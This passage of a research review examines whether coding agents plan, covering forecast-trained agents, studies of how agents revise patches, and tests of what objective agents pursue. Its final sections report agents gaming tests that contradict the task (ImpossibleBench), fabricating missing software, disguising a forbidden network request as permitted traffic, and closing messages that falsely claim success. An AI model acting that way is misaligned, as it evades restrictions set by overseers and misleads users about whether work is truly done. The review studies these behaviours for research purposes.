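This is weaker evidence of foresight. The agent still acts first and reads the result afterwards, and the model that predicts the output is given information no agent would have, including the developer's actual repair and a stronger model's analysis of the bug. The model that judges patches also receives the hidden tests. If it had all this when it chose among the eight attempts, the 68.2 per cent overstates what the system could do on a new bug. Ge and colleagues later used the judging model on finished runs by their own agent. It judged 58.4 per cent of them correctly without the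 developer's repair and 63.2 per cent with it. Neither score is high for a question with two possible answers, though those runs may have differed from the ones the model was trained on.

### Forecasts that execution can check

ANTE, the system that Ge and colleagues built, makes the agent itself forecast each result before it acts. The agent writes a short *belief state* with three parts:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established,
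- a forecast of whether the coming check will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will finish without an error,
- a decision to trust the forecast or to abstain, which means taking the action without committing to the forecast.

Before running all the tests, the calendar agent might have written that `parse_day` now requires a year and the loader supplies it, that the tests will pass, and that it trusts this forecast. The birthday test would have proved the forecast wrong. A simple program compares each forecast with the real output, so no other model has to judge it. Most steps, such as opening a file, have no clear pass or fail result, and only about 13 per cent of steps in the training data had one.

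Training takes place in two stages. Step 1 below is the first stage, and the rest make up the second.

1. *Imitation.* Stronger models solved 6,729 repair tasks, and Ge and colleagues kept 12,500 successful runs. They added a belief state before each action, using the actual result as the forecast. These forecasts are always right because they were written with hindsight, so the model learns the format from them but not how often to expect to be wrong.
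2. *Practice.* The model attempts each new task eight times, writing a belief state before every action.
3. *Forecast loss.* Each forecast that execution can check gives a loss of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. If it gave 80 per cent to a pass and the test passed, the loss is 0.22. If the test failed and the model had given that 20 per cent, the loss is 1.61. Training reduces this loss.
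4. *Decision reward.* On steps with a clear pass or fail, the model normally gains 0.05 for trusting a correct forecast and loses 0.0625 for trusting a wrong one. Abstaining costs 0.02.
5. *Task credit.* A run scores 1 if it solves the task and 0 if not, and each of its steps gets that score minus the average for the eight attempts. If two attempts succeed, their steps get +0.75 and the steps of the other six get −0.25.
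6. *Step credit.* Training groups the steps from all eight attempts that made the same forecast. For each step it adds up the decision rewards from that point to the end of the run, and compares the total with the group's. A step that does better than others with the same forecast gets extra credit.

Ge and colleagues work through an example in which a step that correctly trusted a forecast of failure has a total of 0.03. Steps that forecast failure average −0.019, and those that also trusted the forecast average 0.009. The baseline is halfway between these averages, at −0.005, so the step's extra credit is 0.035 before rescaling. Grouping by forecast matters because trusting a predicted failure may yield a much higher total than trusting a predicted pass.

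The decision reward can favour trusting a forecast that is more likely to be wrong than right. If a forecast has probability q of being right, trusting it gives an average reward of 0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 56 per cent. Because abstaining gives a reward of −0.02, trusting is the better choice whenever q is above 38 per cent. The share of forecasts that the model trusted doubled during practice, but a model that was right 44 per cent of the time would have had reason to trust more of them even if its forecasts had not improved.

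### What the forecasts add

On steps with a clear pass or fail, the 32-billion-parameter model's forecasting accuracy rose from 44 to 69 per cent during practice. Ge and colleagues also compared several versions of the agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Version of the 32B agent | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with no further training | 25.0% |
| Imitation, no belief states | 45.8% |
| Imitation, with belief states | 46.4% |
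| Imitation and practice, no belief states | 51.0% |
| The same, with a written memory of past steps | 52.4% |
| Belief states and forecast loss, but no decision reward or step credit | 54.2% |
| Full ANTE | 57.2% |
| Full ANTE, also choosing between actions by forecast | 57.8% |

The rise from 25.0 to 57.2 per cent came mostly from ordinary training, since the matched baseline without belief states reached 51.0. The belief states and the signals built on them account for the remaining 6.2 points. The equivalent gains were 2.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.4 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Repeated evaluations of the 32-billion-parameter agents varied by about a point, but they all used the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the gain would vary between training runs.

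The increase in forecast accuracy may partly reflect a change in how often checks pass. In the imitation data, excluding the final submissions of these successful runs, checks probably passed and failed about equally often, so an agent that always forecast failure would be right about half the time. As an agent gets better at repairs, more of its checks pass, which makes a pass easier to guess. Comparing the 69 per cent with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome at each point in training would show how much of the rise was foresight.

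Better performance also does not prove that the forecasts guide the actions. The model writes its reasoning, then the belief state, then the action, and the reasoning often already names the action. In one training example, the agent writes "Let me run this to confirm the failure" and then forecasts a failure. Such a forecast may describe a choice the agent has already made. The training could still help, because learning to predict results may improve the internal states that the model's actions depend on, and the extra credit gives the model feedback on individual steps.

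In the version in the table's last row, the model and harness together definitely choose actions for their predicted results. When the agent abstains or predicts a failure, the harness has the model write three alternative actions, each with its own forecast. The harness scores a predicted pass 3, no result 1 and a failure 0, adds 1 for a predicted clean finish, and executes the action with the highest total. This added only 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 points for the small, medium and large models, and the gains for the small and large models are within the noise.

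The scoring rule also favours actions that the agent expects to succeed, even when a failure would be the useful result. While working on a bug in the web framework Django, the agent chose the one of four candidate actions for which it had predicted that its reproduction script would pass. The script failed, and the agent took this as confirmation of the bug and then fixed it. The prediction was wrong and the repair came from reacting to the result, although Ge and colleagues present the case as foresight guiding the agent.

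### Predicting what else a change breaks

ANTE's forecasts are about the agent's own next result. The more damaging effects of an edit may appear somewhere the agent never looks. Suppose the birthday reminders were a separate program, in its own repository, that used `parse_day` from the calendar. After the edit, the calendar's tests would all pass, but the reminders would fail later. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which components a change will break, which they call the change's *blast set*.

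The usual way to predict which components a change will break is static dependency analysis, which extracts a graph of which components use which and marks everything connected to the changed component. It also marks components that the change wouldn't break, and it misses connections that aren't in the graph. In the artificial systems that Su and colleagues generated, these missing connections accounted for 34.8 per cent of the broken components.

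The training data came from restoring a system to the same starting state, applying several different changes to it in turn, and running the affected components after each. Unlike ordinary trajectories, which record only the result of the action the agent took, this data also records the results of the alternatives, which a planner has to compare.

On 90 forecasts for artificial systems not used in training, the model averaged an F1 of 0.571 over three training runs, against 0.431 for the dependency graph. The graph was better at following the connections it contained, but the model was better at predicting failures that spread through connections missing from the graph, with an F1 of 0.304 against 0.189. On real libraries, the scores for such failures were 0.198 and 0.137, so both methods missed most of them or raised many false alarms. A logistic regression that used little more than the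 types of connection and change had the highest overall F1 in the tests on artificial systems, so it is possible to beat the graph without a sophisticated model of software.

Su and colleagues then tested whether this training improved decisions. A small agent, with 3 billion parameters, had to list the components that a change might break and choose which ones to update in advance. The training raised the share of affected components it listed from 44 to 59 per cent and lowered the number left broken from 0.60 to 0.36 per task. An agent trained with their adaptation of Code World Model's approach listed 53 per cent and left 0.50 broken per task. The first agent did not consult a separate forecast before acting, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show whether it predicted better or chose better.

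### Why accuracy does not settle the value of a forecast

Two forecasters with the same F1 score can lead to different decisions. Suppose change X would break components A and B, change Y would break A, B and C, and neither would break D.

| | Actually breaks | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change X | A, B | A | A, B, C, D |
| Change Y | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |

Both forecasters have an F1 of 0.67 on X and 0.80 on Y. In the agent experiment, the penalty was 0.25 for each broken component and 0.05 for each one updated in advance. If the agent has to make change X, the first forecast leads it to update A and leave B to break, for a penalty of 0.30. The second leads it to update all four components, including two that would not have broken, for a penalty of only 0.20. But if the agent can choose between X and Y and picks the change with fewer predicted breakages, the first forecast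 correctly leads it to X, while the false alarms in the second lead it to Y.

Su and colleagues found much the same in their own data. They added random errors to the true answers until the F1 matched the trained model's. Compared with these noisy answers, the trained model's forecasts led to better decisions about what to update but worse choices between changes.

The value of a forecast also depends on the cost of testing. With the costs above, an agent should update a component if its chance of breaking is above 20 per cent. If the agent can test a component for 0.01 before deciding, the test is worthwhile whenever that chance is between 5 and 80 per cent. In a separate set of 40 tasks, where a higher score is better, acting on the model's forecasts scored 0.757 and acting on the dependency graph scored 0.685. Testing every component scored 0.826, or 0.780 when tests cost twice as much.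 Forecasts were most useful for deciding when to test. An agent that ran a trial of the whole system only when its forecasts made one worthwhile scored 0.823, the same as always running the trial, and spent a fifth as much on trials.

Running the tests takes little time or compute in many repositories, so a good planner would often make a plausible change and see what happens. An agent that edits, tests and corrects may be unable to predict the effects of its edits, or it may not need to.

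### Do ordinary agents look ahead?

Ge and colleagues state that most existing coding agents "never look ahead". Silva and colleagues, by contrast, trained probes that seemed to predict from agents' activations, up to about 25 steps ahead, whether the program would pass its tests. Both claims are about agents not trained to make forecasts, and both are stronger than the evidence supports.

The claim that agents never look ahead rests mainly on how they are trained. Training usually rewards only the final result, so nothing directly teaches an agent to predict each step. But predicting results would help it succeed, so it might learn to do so anyway, and Code World Model checked its predictions in a way that its training had not directly targeted. In one failed run that Ge and colleagues describe, a patch to Django passed the target tests but broke logins on sites with custom user accounts.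 The agent had tried to run the authentication tests, so it may have suspected where the damage would be, but it couldn't get the tests to start and submitted the patch anyway. Even the purely reactive agent in their illustration predicts, before editing, that its change will make the failing test pass, though it ignores the side effects.

The probe evidence also doesn't establish that agents foresee the effects of their actions, because the probes may have detected only the program's current state or how far the run had progressed.

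Ordinary agents probably often expect certain direct effects of their edits but frequently overlook the indirect ones. It is still unknown whether those expectations influence their choices. In ANTE's results table, adding forecasts to the imitation stage raised the score by only 0.6 points, which is weak evidence that forecasts don't automatically help.

Researchers could ask an untrained agent for a forecast before each test and compare its accuracy with that of a constant guess, but this would show whether the agent can forecast, not whether it uses its forecasts. To measure use, they could give agents two versions of the calendar repository, only one of which has a test for the birthday reminders. In that version, breaking the reminders would be obvious and easy to undo. In both versions, the agent would read the list of tests before editing `parse_day`. An agent that only reacts would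 have no reason to behave differently until a test failed. An agent that foresaw a failure no test would catch should search for other uses of the function more often in the version without the reminder test. The difference would have to appear across many kinds of bug, because a model might have learned to be careful whenever tests are sparse.

A stronger test would hold the forecast constant and change the goal. Researchers could insert the sentence "this edit will stop the birthday reminders" into an agent's reasoning. In half the runs the user would want to keep the reminders, and in the other half the user would have asked to remove them. An agent that had merely learned to back away from warnings would avoid the edit in both cases, while an agent that used the forecast to choose would avoid it only for the first user. Changing the sentence to "this edit will not affect the birthday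 reminders" should reverse both of the second agent's choices, and inserting a neutral sentence would show how much any interruption changes an agent's behaviour. To test forecasts that the agent never writes down, researchers would have to make the equivalent change in its activations, with the same two users.

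## How agents test a hypothesis and revise a fix

An agent that cannot foresee what an edit will break can still run the code, look at the result and correct itself, as the calendar agent did twice. Whether this counts towards planning depends on why the agent makes the correction. It may have concluded from a failed test that its explanation of the bug was wrong, or it may have learned in training that another edit usually follows a failed test. When a result contradicts its explanation, an agent that uses evidence should drop the explanation, while one that follows a routine will probably patch the same place again.

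### Thoughts, actions and results

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) looked for this difference by reading trajectories. They took 40 runs each from RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, an agent that searches for the faulty code and then writes a patch without testing it. About ten of each agent's 40 runs had succeeded. They split every run into iterations of a thought, an action and a result, and labelled by hand how each part related to the next, about 14,000 pairs in all. They counted an action as aligned with a thought if it carried the thought out, as when an agent writes that it needs to see where a function is used and then searches for it. For each result, they asked whether the next thought built on it, misread it or ignored it, and whether it affected the next action.

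| Share of pairs (successful runs / failed runs) | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action does not follow from the thought | 0.8% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 3.5% | 0% / 4.8% |
| Next thought ignores the result | 1.7% / 3.6% | 2.8% / 7.4% | 8.1% / 5.7% |
| Next thought misreads the result | 4.0% / 3.3% | 2.8% / 3.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Result has no effect on the next action | 0.9% / 6.5% | 2.7% / 5.3% | 21.7% / 27.2% |
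| Agent repeats the same action | 5.3% / 11.3% | 0.5% / 1.3% | 0% / 7.3% |

Failed runs contained more repetition and more results that changed nothing, but some of the differences are small. AutoCodeRover's ten successful runs were so short that a single event changes its figures by about two points. RepairAgent misread results slightly more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

RepairAgent's successful runs took 22 iterations on average, while its failed runs continued until they reached the harness's limit of 40. The gap therefore partly reflects that limit. The failed runs also had more chances to go wrong because they were longer. A mismatch between thought and action occurred in 12 of the 30 failed runs and one of the ten successful ones, although the rate per iteration was low in both.

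In one of those mismatches, RepairAgent found a correct patch for a bug labelled Compress_13 but failed to keep it. At iteration 5 it wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests passed. It then tried to refine the fix and submitted an empty patch. At iteration 6 it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked, and it continued until iteration 38.

However, the labels do not distinguish an agent that responds to evidence from one that follows a routine. A result directly triggered the next action in about 64 per cent of RepairAgent's pairs, but a new patch after a failed test would count as such a case, so an agent that always patched after failures would score well. In its failed runs, RepairAgent often wrote that the last fix had failed and that it needed another, without saying why the fix had failed. RepairAgent also used GPT-3.5, which was a weak model even when the study came out,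 so the figures are best treated as a baseline.

### The right place and the wrong fix

Later studies used stronger models and found that many failures come after an agent has located the bug. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of OpenHands and SWE-agent, both with Claude Sonnet models, and of Prometheus, which used GPT-4o or Mistral's Devstral Medium. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by 13 per cent for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite and by 83 per cent for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified. This may only be because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. Showing that persistence itself contributes to failure would require comparing runs of the same task.

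In 73 to 81 per cent of the failed runs on Lite and 59 to 67 per cent of those on Verified, the patch changed every file that the developer's repair had changed. Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that failures often come from mistakes in detailed reasoning about the code rather than in navigating the repository.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, measured how often agents edited the right functions in 16,758 trajectories from seven models and three harnesses. They counted an agent as having done so if it changed at least half of the functions in the developer's repair. With the five stronger models, which included GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, agents met that standard in 60 to 69 per cent of their failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, they met it in only 21 to 33 per cent of failures in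 SWE-agent, because they more often missed the relevant files or functions.

The share also depends on how researchers match functions. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that even among successful patches, only 21 to 34 per cent changed every function the developer had changed. Kim and colleagues found that when several models solved the same task, they changed exactly the same functions 94 per cent of the time. The studies probably identify functions differently, so "two thirds of failures" is a reasonable estimate for strong models on SWE-bench Verified but shouldn't be applied to other software.

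Kim and colleagues then classified 914 of the failed runs in which the agent had worked in the right part of the code. In 29 per cent, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived into its final patch. In another 11 per cent, it had written something close to the developer's repair and later overwritten or damaged it. In five runs the intermediate patch was identical to the developer's, and all five patches passed the benchmark when resubmitted. An agent that evaluated its own work correctly would have stopped there. These runs are evidence against the agents' coherence, which Carlsmith's later essay requires of a planner, although a misleading test could also lead a coherent agent to abandon a correct patch.

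The largest of these studies, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), covers 143,209 runs by 117 models on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that draws on recent GitHub activity. Badertdinov and Golubev classified each command with fixed rules. They did not read the models' reasoning or compare successful runs with failed ones, so their results describe the agents' working habits.

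Those habits were stable across repositories. The study summarised each combination of model and harness in eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent reading files and how often the agent checked its changes after the last edit. It then computed the same profiles on a different set of repositories and matched each one to its closest counterpart in the first set. Among 111 combinations, the match was correct 85 per cent of the time, against 0.9 per cent by chance. The tasks were not the same for every agent, which may have made the matching easier. Even so, agents evidently carry much of their way of working from one project to the next, as the routine account predicts. Because the profiles average over hundreds of tasks, they can still hide adaptation within a single task.

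Agents with different habits can succeed equally often. On one task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts, Opus took about 70 actions and ran tests nine times, while Sol took 20 actions and ran tests between three and four times. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from its lowest to its highest measured setting, the average run grew from 31 to 54 actions. Most of the extra actions were reading and exploring. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 13 to 67 per cent, but the number of times it ran tests barely changed.

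### Withholding the results

If revision matters, agents should do worse without test results. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode the same 200 SWE-bench tasks under several conditions. In the strictest, they told the agent not to run tests or project scripts and did not install the software the projects needed, so any attempt gave no useful output. The agent could still read, search and edit files. In the least restrictive, it could run anything.

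Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63 per cent of the tasks without running the project and 64 per cent with full access. The gap averaged 1.25 percentage points across Claude Code and Codex, well within the variation between reruns. OpenCode, with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 10 per cent either way. In 54 to 66 per cent of Claude Code and Codex runs, the agent made only one edit. Benchmark scores that come mostly from first attempts are therefore weak evidence of how agents revise.

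*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, then used prompts to change how often agents wrote tests. Before the change, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4 per cent of the tasks and solved 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent. When prompted to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so on most tasks and again solved 359 of the 500, gaining 27 and losing 27. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 solved 9 fewer. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6 percentage points for both Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2. Agents in every condition could still run the repository's own tests.

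These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that removing the reproduction or validation phase from SWE-agent's prompt lowered success. The later experiments mostly used stronger models, which may need tests less often because they can work out the fault by reading the code or because they have memorized the repair. Neither experiment can separate these explanations or show that an agent ignores the results it receives.

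### Tests that share the agent's mistake

Lin and colleagues report that another reason running tests helped so little is that the agents' own checks usually missed wrong repairs. In 81 to 100 per cent of the tasks that Claude Code and Codex failed, their patches had passed those checks.

A reproduction test depends on two guesses, one about what triggers the bug and one about what the program should do instead. If the agent takes both from its explanation of the bug, the test will tend to pass once the agent has acted on that explanation, whether or not the explanation is right. Take the lowest figure from Lin and colleagues, and suppose that a correct patch always passes the agent's own checks. For an agent that solves 64 per cent of its tasks, the chance that a patch is right once the checks have passed is

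0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.81) ≈ 0.69.

Passing the checks therefore raises the chance by at most five points. At the highest figure, 100 per cent, the agent learns nothing from passing. The checks may still have helped earlier in a run by rejecting worse patches, but agents that could not run the project did nearly as well.

Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a case from the algebra library SymPy in which an operation on polynomials returned the wrong answer. SWE-agent, Prometheus and OpenHands all reproduced the error. SWE-agent suspected that the code was dividing as though its numbers had to be integers, added a check for this and solved the task. Prometheus and OpenHands decided that the fault lay in how the code handled symbols. When Prometheus tested its change, it got a recursion error and wrote more code to deal with it. It reasoned about the error several times without returning to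 its first hypothesis. OpenHands also patched a series of increasingly unrelated errors. Its final patch passed its own tests but failed the repository's test for polynomial division.

Both agents responded to each new error message with an edit aimed at that error, but neither treated the growing number of unrelated errors as evidence that the original explanation was wrong. Bouzenia and Pradel's labels could not show this because they relate each step only to the next one, and every step would look like a sensible response to the one before.

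A bad test can also reject a good repair, as many of the Agentless reproduction tests did, and an agent with such a test may keep changing a correct patch. Checking that a test fails before the repair is not enough to prevent this, and Bouzenia and Pradel found that OpenHands sometimes skipped even that check when it wrote reproduction tests.

An agent can reduce the problem by gathering evidence that doesn't depend on its hypothesis. Chen and colleagues found that agents' test files contained far more statements that print a value than ones that check for an expected value. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 prints and 5 checks per solved task. A printed value can show an agent something it didn't predict, which a check for the predicted answer may not do, though Chen and colleagues leave open which outputs change an agent's diagnosis.

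Two systems make the agent gather more independent evidence. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) guides the diagnosis with several reproduction tests that cover different aspects of a bug, and it beat two simpler agents on SWE-bench Pro by 8.0 to 8.9 points on average. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) has the model reason about inputs and expected outputs before it generates tests. This raised MiniMax-M3's success rate on tasks from SWE-bench Pro from 61 to 68 per cent. These gains suggest that better tests lead to better repairs, at least on harder tasks than those Lin and colleagues used. However, the comparisons are between whole systems, so the tests may not explain all of the gains, and SWE-Doctor also cost more per task.

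### Altering the results

Withholding test results shows how much an agent needs them, but altering them would show more directly whether its next action depends on what it sees.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, came close to this with six very small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one of his two settings, the models repaired short Python programs. He fixed a failed attempt in the record and then varied what followed it: the real error message, a false report of success, or a neutral acknowledgement that gave no verdict. For each version he computed how likely the model was to write the failed attempt again. He defined the *corrective gain* as

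G = log P(same attempt, before it was made) − log P(same attempt, after the record shows that it failed).

A positive G means that the failure makes the model less likely to repeat itself. Gumaan found a negative G for every model. With four fixed actions to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The neutral acknowledgement raised this probability nearly as much as the error message did, so about 83 per cent of the effect came from having the failed attempt in the context, where the model could copy it. In the repair setting, the error message did push the models slightly away from the failed code, but their tendency to copy it was much stronger.

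These models used the evidence a little, but they mostly wrote out of habit. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models and may be small in a frontier model. Gumaan found that replacing the failed attempt with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 per cent of the harm. How well an agent revises therefore depends partly on how its harness records failures.

Other experiments bear on the question for larger agents. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developer's repair before the agent started. The report still describes a bug, but a sound reproduction test now passes, so the agent should leave the code alone. The paper's title states its conclusion. This design changes what the agent will observe, compared with an ordinary run on the same task, without faking any output. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026)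 gave a Qwen3.5 Flash agent randomly assigned notes after failed submissions on short programming problems, some of which had contradictory tests. Some notes were neutral, and others encouraged the agent to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The encouraging notes had more effect when the agent had few attempts left or could see only a few failing tests, so its response to the same message depended on its situation. However, the notes gave advice and did not report results.

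The third, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), used the most suitable design but a different kind of task. Agents that look up evidence to answer questions received accurate evidence, misleading evidence or none, inside the same loop. Comparing all three conditions separates the benefit of good feedback from the harm of bad feedback, which comparing only two cannot do. No published experiment appears to have done this with test results for a strong agent repairing a real repository.

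### How far revision meets the condition

On the behavioural reading, the way agents revise their fixes partly meets the planning condition. Agents respond to most results, and the better ones recover from failed edits. Agents are much worse at giving up an explanation that their own tests seem to support. Strong agents often face no obstacle on the standard tasks because their first edit works.

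Revision is weak evidence for the representational reading, because an agent can react to an error message without any model of the program. The experiment that kept agents from running code is more relevant, because an agent that repairs unfamiliar code without running it must have worked out something about what the code does, unless it remembered the fix.

The causal reading remains untested. Researchers could test it by showing an agent a passing reproduction test both before and after the edit. After the edit, a pass supports the repair, but before the edit it means that the test does not capture the bug or that the agent has misunderstood the report. An agent that treats a pass as permission to continue would go on to edit the code in both cases. An agent that uses the result as evidence would stop when the test passes before the edit, and change its test or its hypothesis. Swapping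 a pass for a failure would not be enough, because a purely reactive agent would also respond to a forged failure.

To run this experiment, researchers would save a trajectory just before the reproduction test and copy it many times. They would continue some copies with the true output, some with the altered output, and some, as a control, with a neutral result such as a notice that the command had timed out. One drawback is that a capable agent may notice that the altered output doesn't fit the code it has read and run the test again. That would still be informative, because only an agent with some model of the program could spot the mismatch. To avoid the mismatch, researchers could instead change a file that the agent has not opened, so that the test really produces the altered output.

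A second version would keep the output the same and change the hypothesis. Two copies of a run would receive the same error message. In the first copy, the agent's recorded reasoning would attribute the error to a function that could produce it, and in the second, to a function that could not. If both copies next edit the same function, the agent is reacting only to the message. If only the second copy drops its hypothesis, the agent is comparing the message with what it expected, which is the kind of dependence the causal reading requires.

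## What objective a coding agent pursues

An agent that keeps editing code until a test passes may be aiming for a working program or only for a passing test. On most tasks both aims lead to the same behavior, so researchers have had to build or find tasks where they conflict.

### Four candidates

Suppose the calendar repository contains a test that saves appointments for 27, 28 and 29 February 2028 and reloads them, but expects only two because of a typo. The user has asked for every saved appointment to reappear. A correct repair returns all three, so it fails this test, which the agent can read and run. The agent's next step depends on its objective.

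| Objective | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Resolving the issue as the user means it | Brings back all three appointments, leaves the test failing and reports that its expected number is wrong |
| Making the visible tests pass | Makes the program return two appointments in the case the test checks |
| Satisfying the grader | Whatever it expects the final grading to accept, which might be two appointments or three |
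| Producing text that resembles a successful run | Writes that it has fixed the bug and that all the tests pass, whether or not this is true |

Without the typing error, all four objectives would lead to the same patch and the same closing message. A high score on an ordinary benchmark is therefore little evidence of which objective an agent has.

An agent can meet the planning condition while pursuing an objective the user did not intend. Carlsmith's argument is largely about planners of this kind, so an agent that aims at passing tests could meet the condition just as one that aims at a working calendar could. An agent that only produces plausible text could not, because it would not be choosing actions for their effects on the repository. It would be closer to the language model that writes a business plan on request, which Carlsmith excludes.

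In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on simple building tasks. The models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, and the researchers excluded these models from the study. A model that invents its own measurement results is continuing a familiar kind of transcript. A coding harness makes inventing results harder by putting the real output into the context after every action, although the agent's closing message can still falsely claim success.

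### A fixed end and varying means

In 1890 the psychologist William James proposed a test of purpose that suits this problem. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card that covers it and stay there, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. He keeps the same goal and changes how he pursues it. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, the philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) explain planning with James's phrase "fixed end, varying means", and hold that only systems that plan in this sense are candidates for power-seeking.

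Coding agents pass a simple version of this test whenever one edit fails and they try another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* offers less routine examples, because its evaluators cut the agents off from the internet. In a few runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling could not download software that a project needed, so they fabricated a stand-in for it. In another run, Gemini disguised a forbidden network request as permitted traffic. In each case, the agent changed its means when it met an obstacle. The fabricated software worked only in the agent's own workspace and was not in the patch, so the goal that stayed fixed was apparently a passing result there rather than a repair that someone else could use.

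Such runs were rare, and Gemini's fabrications affected only 3 of the 642 tasks. Programmers routinely write stand-ins for missing software so they can test everything else, and some of these agents may have been doing the same without considering whether the patch would work elsewhere. James's test also has a more general limit. Romeo's climbing the wall shows that he wants something in the garden, but we would have to move Juliet to learn whether he wants her.

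### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This is close to the standard Carlsmith applies to planning. They imagine agents that pursue a given goal with every possible degree of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. They then find the imagined agent that best predicts the real one, and measure how much better its predictions are than random guesses. For a single choice between two options, where the real agent picks the option that serves the goal with probability p, the score works out as

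p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for goal-directedness. One that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A system that cannot affect an outcome also scores 0, so a thermostat with a broken boiler is not goal-directed towards a warm room, even if it keeps signalling for heat.

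A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable, so one has to check separately whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it. The score also doesn't distinguish a plan to get the cheese from a habit of following the smell, as long as the smell reliably leads to the cheese. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether an agent's behaviour is nearly optimal for many simple reward functions, each of which gives reward in only a few situations. The paper tests the measure in toy environments.

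A low score on such measures may reflect a lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_agent is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of random choices, and R_capable is the result the model would get by making full use of the abilities it shows on separate, smaller tasks. Suppose a model has to pick the two blocks that make the tallest tower. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's skill at measuring blocks would give 17, and the model achieves 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

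The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, but a model could repeat them any number of times. Every model measured less when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in a similar order on every task, and encouragement in the prompt helped only a little.

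Coding agents can be slack in the same way. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes runs in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement but chooses one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Flash in mini-SWE-agent reinterpreted the requirement, failed 2 of the 69 tests and so failed the task. The result satisfied neither the user nor the grader, so one shouldn't attribute every departure from the user's wishes to pursuit of a high score.

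Everitt and colleagues test only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that has learned in training to finish quickly might take fewer measurements in their tasks because it is also pursuing speed. Arghal and colleagues ran a test that can reveal such extra aims. They gave their maze agent two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would do so in about half. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a choice between two equally good repairs, only one of which also makes an irrelevant failing test pass.

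### When the tests contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created conflicts like the one in the calendar example on a large scale in *ImpossibleBench*. They had a language model alter the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. One version of each task changed a single expected value, and the other added a check that contradicted an existing one. No correct program can pass either version, so an agent that passes must have prioritized passing the tests over following the written task. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

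GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, but only 2.9 per cent of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Pass rates on the tasks with contradictory tests varied greatly with the instructions.

| Tasks with contradictory tests | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
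| SWE-bench, strict, with a way to hand the task back | 9% | 12% | Much smaller fall |
| LiveCodeBench, looser instructions | 92% | Over 85% | – |
| LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | – |

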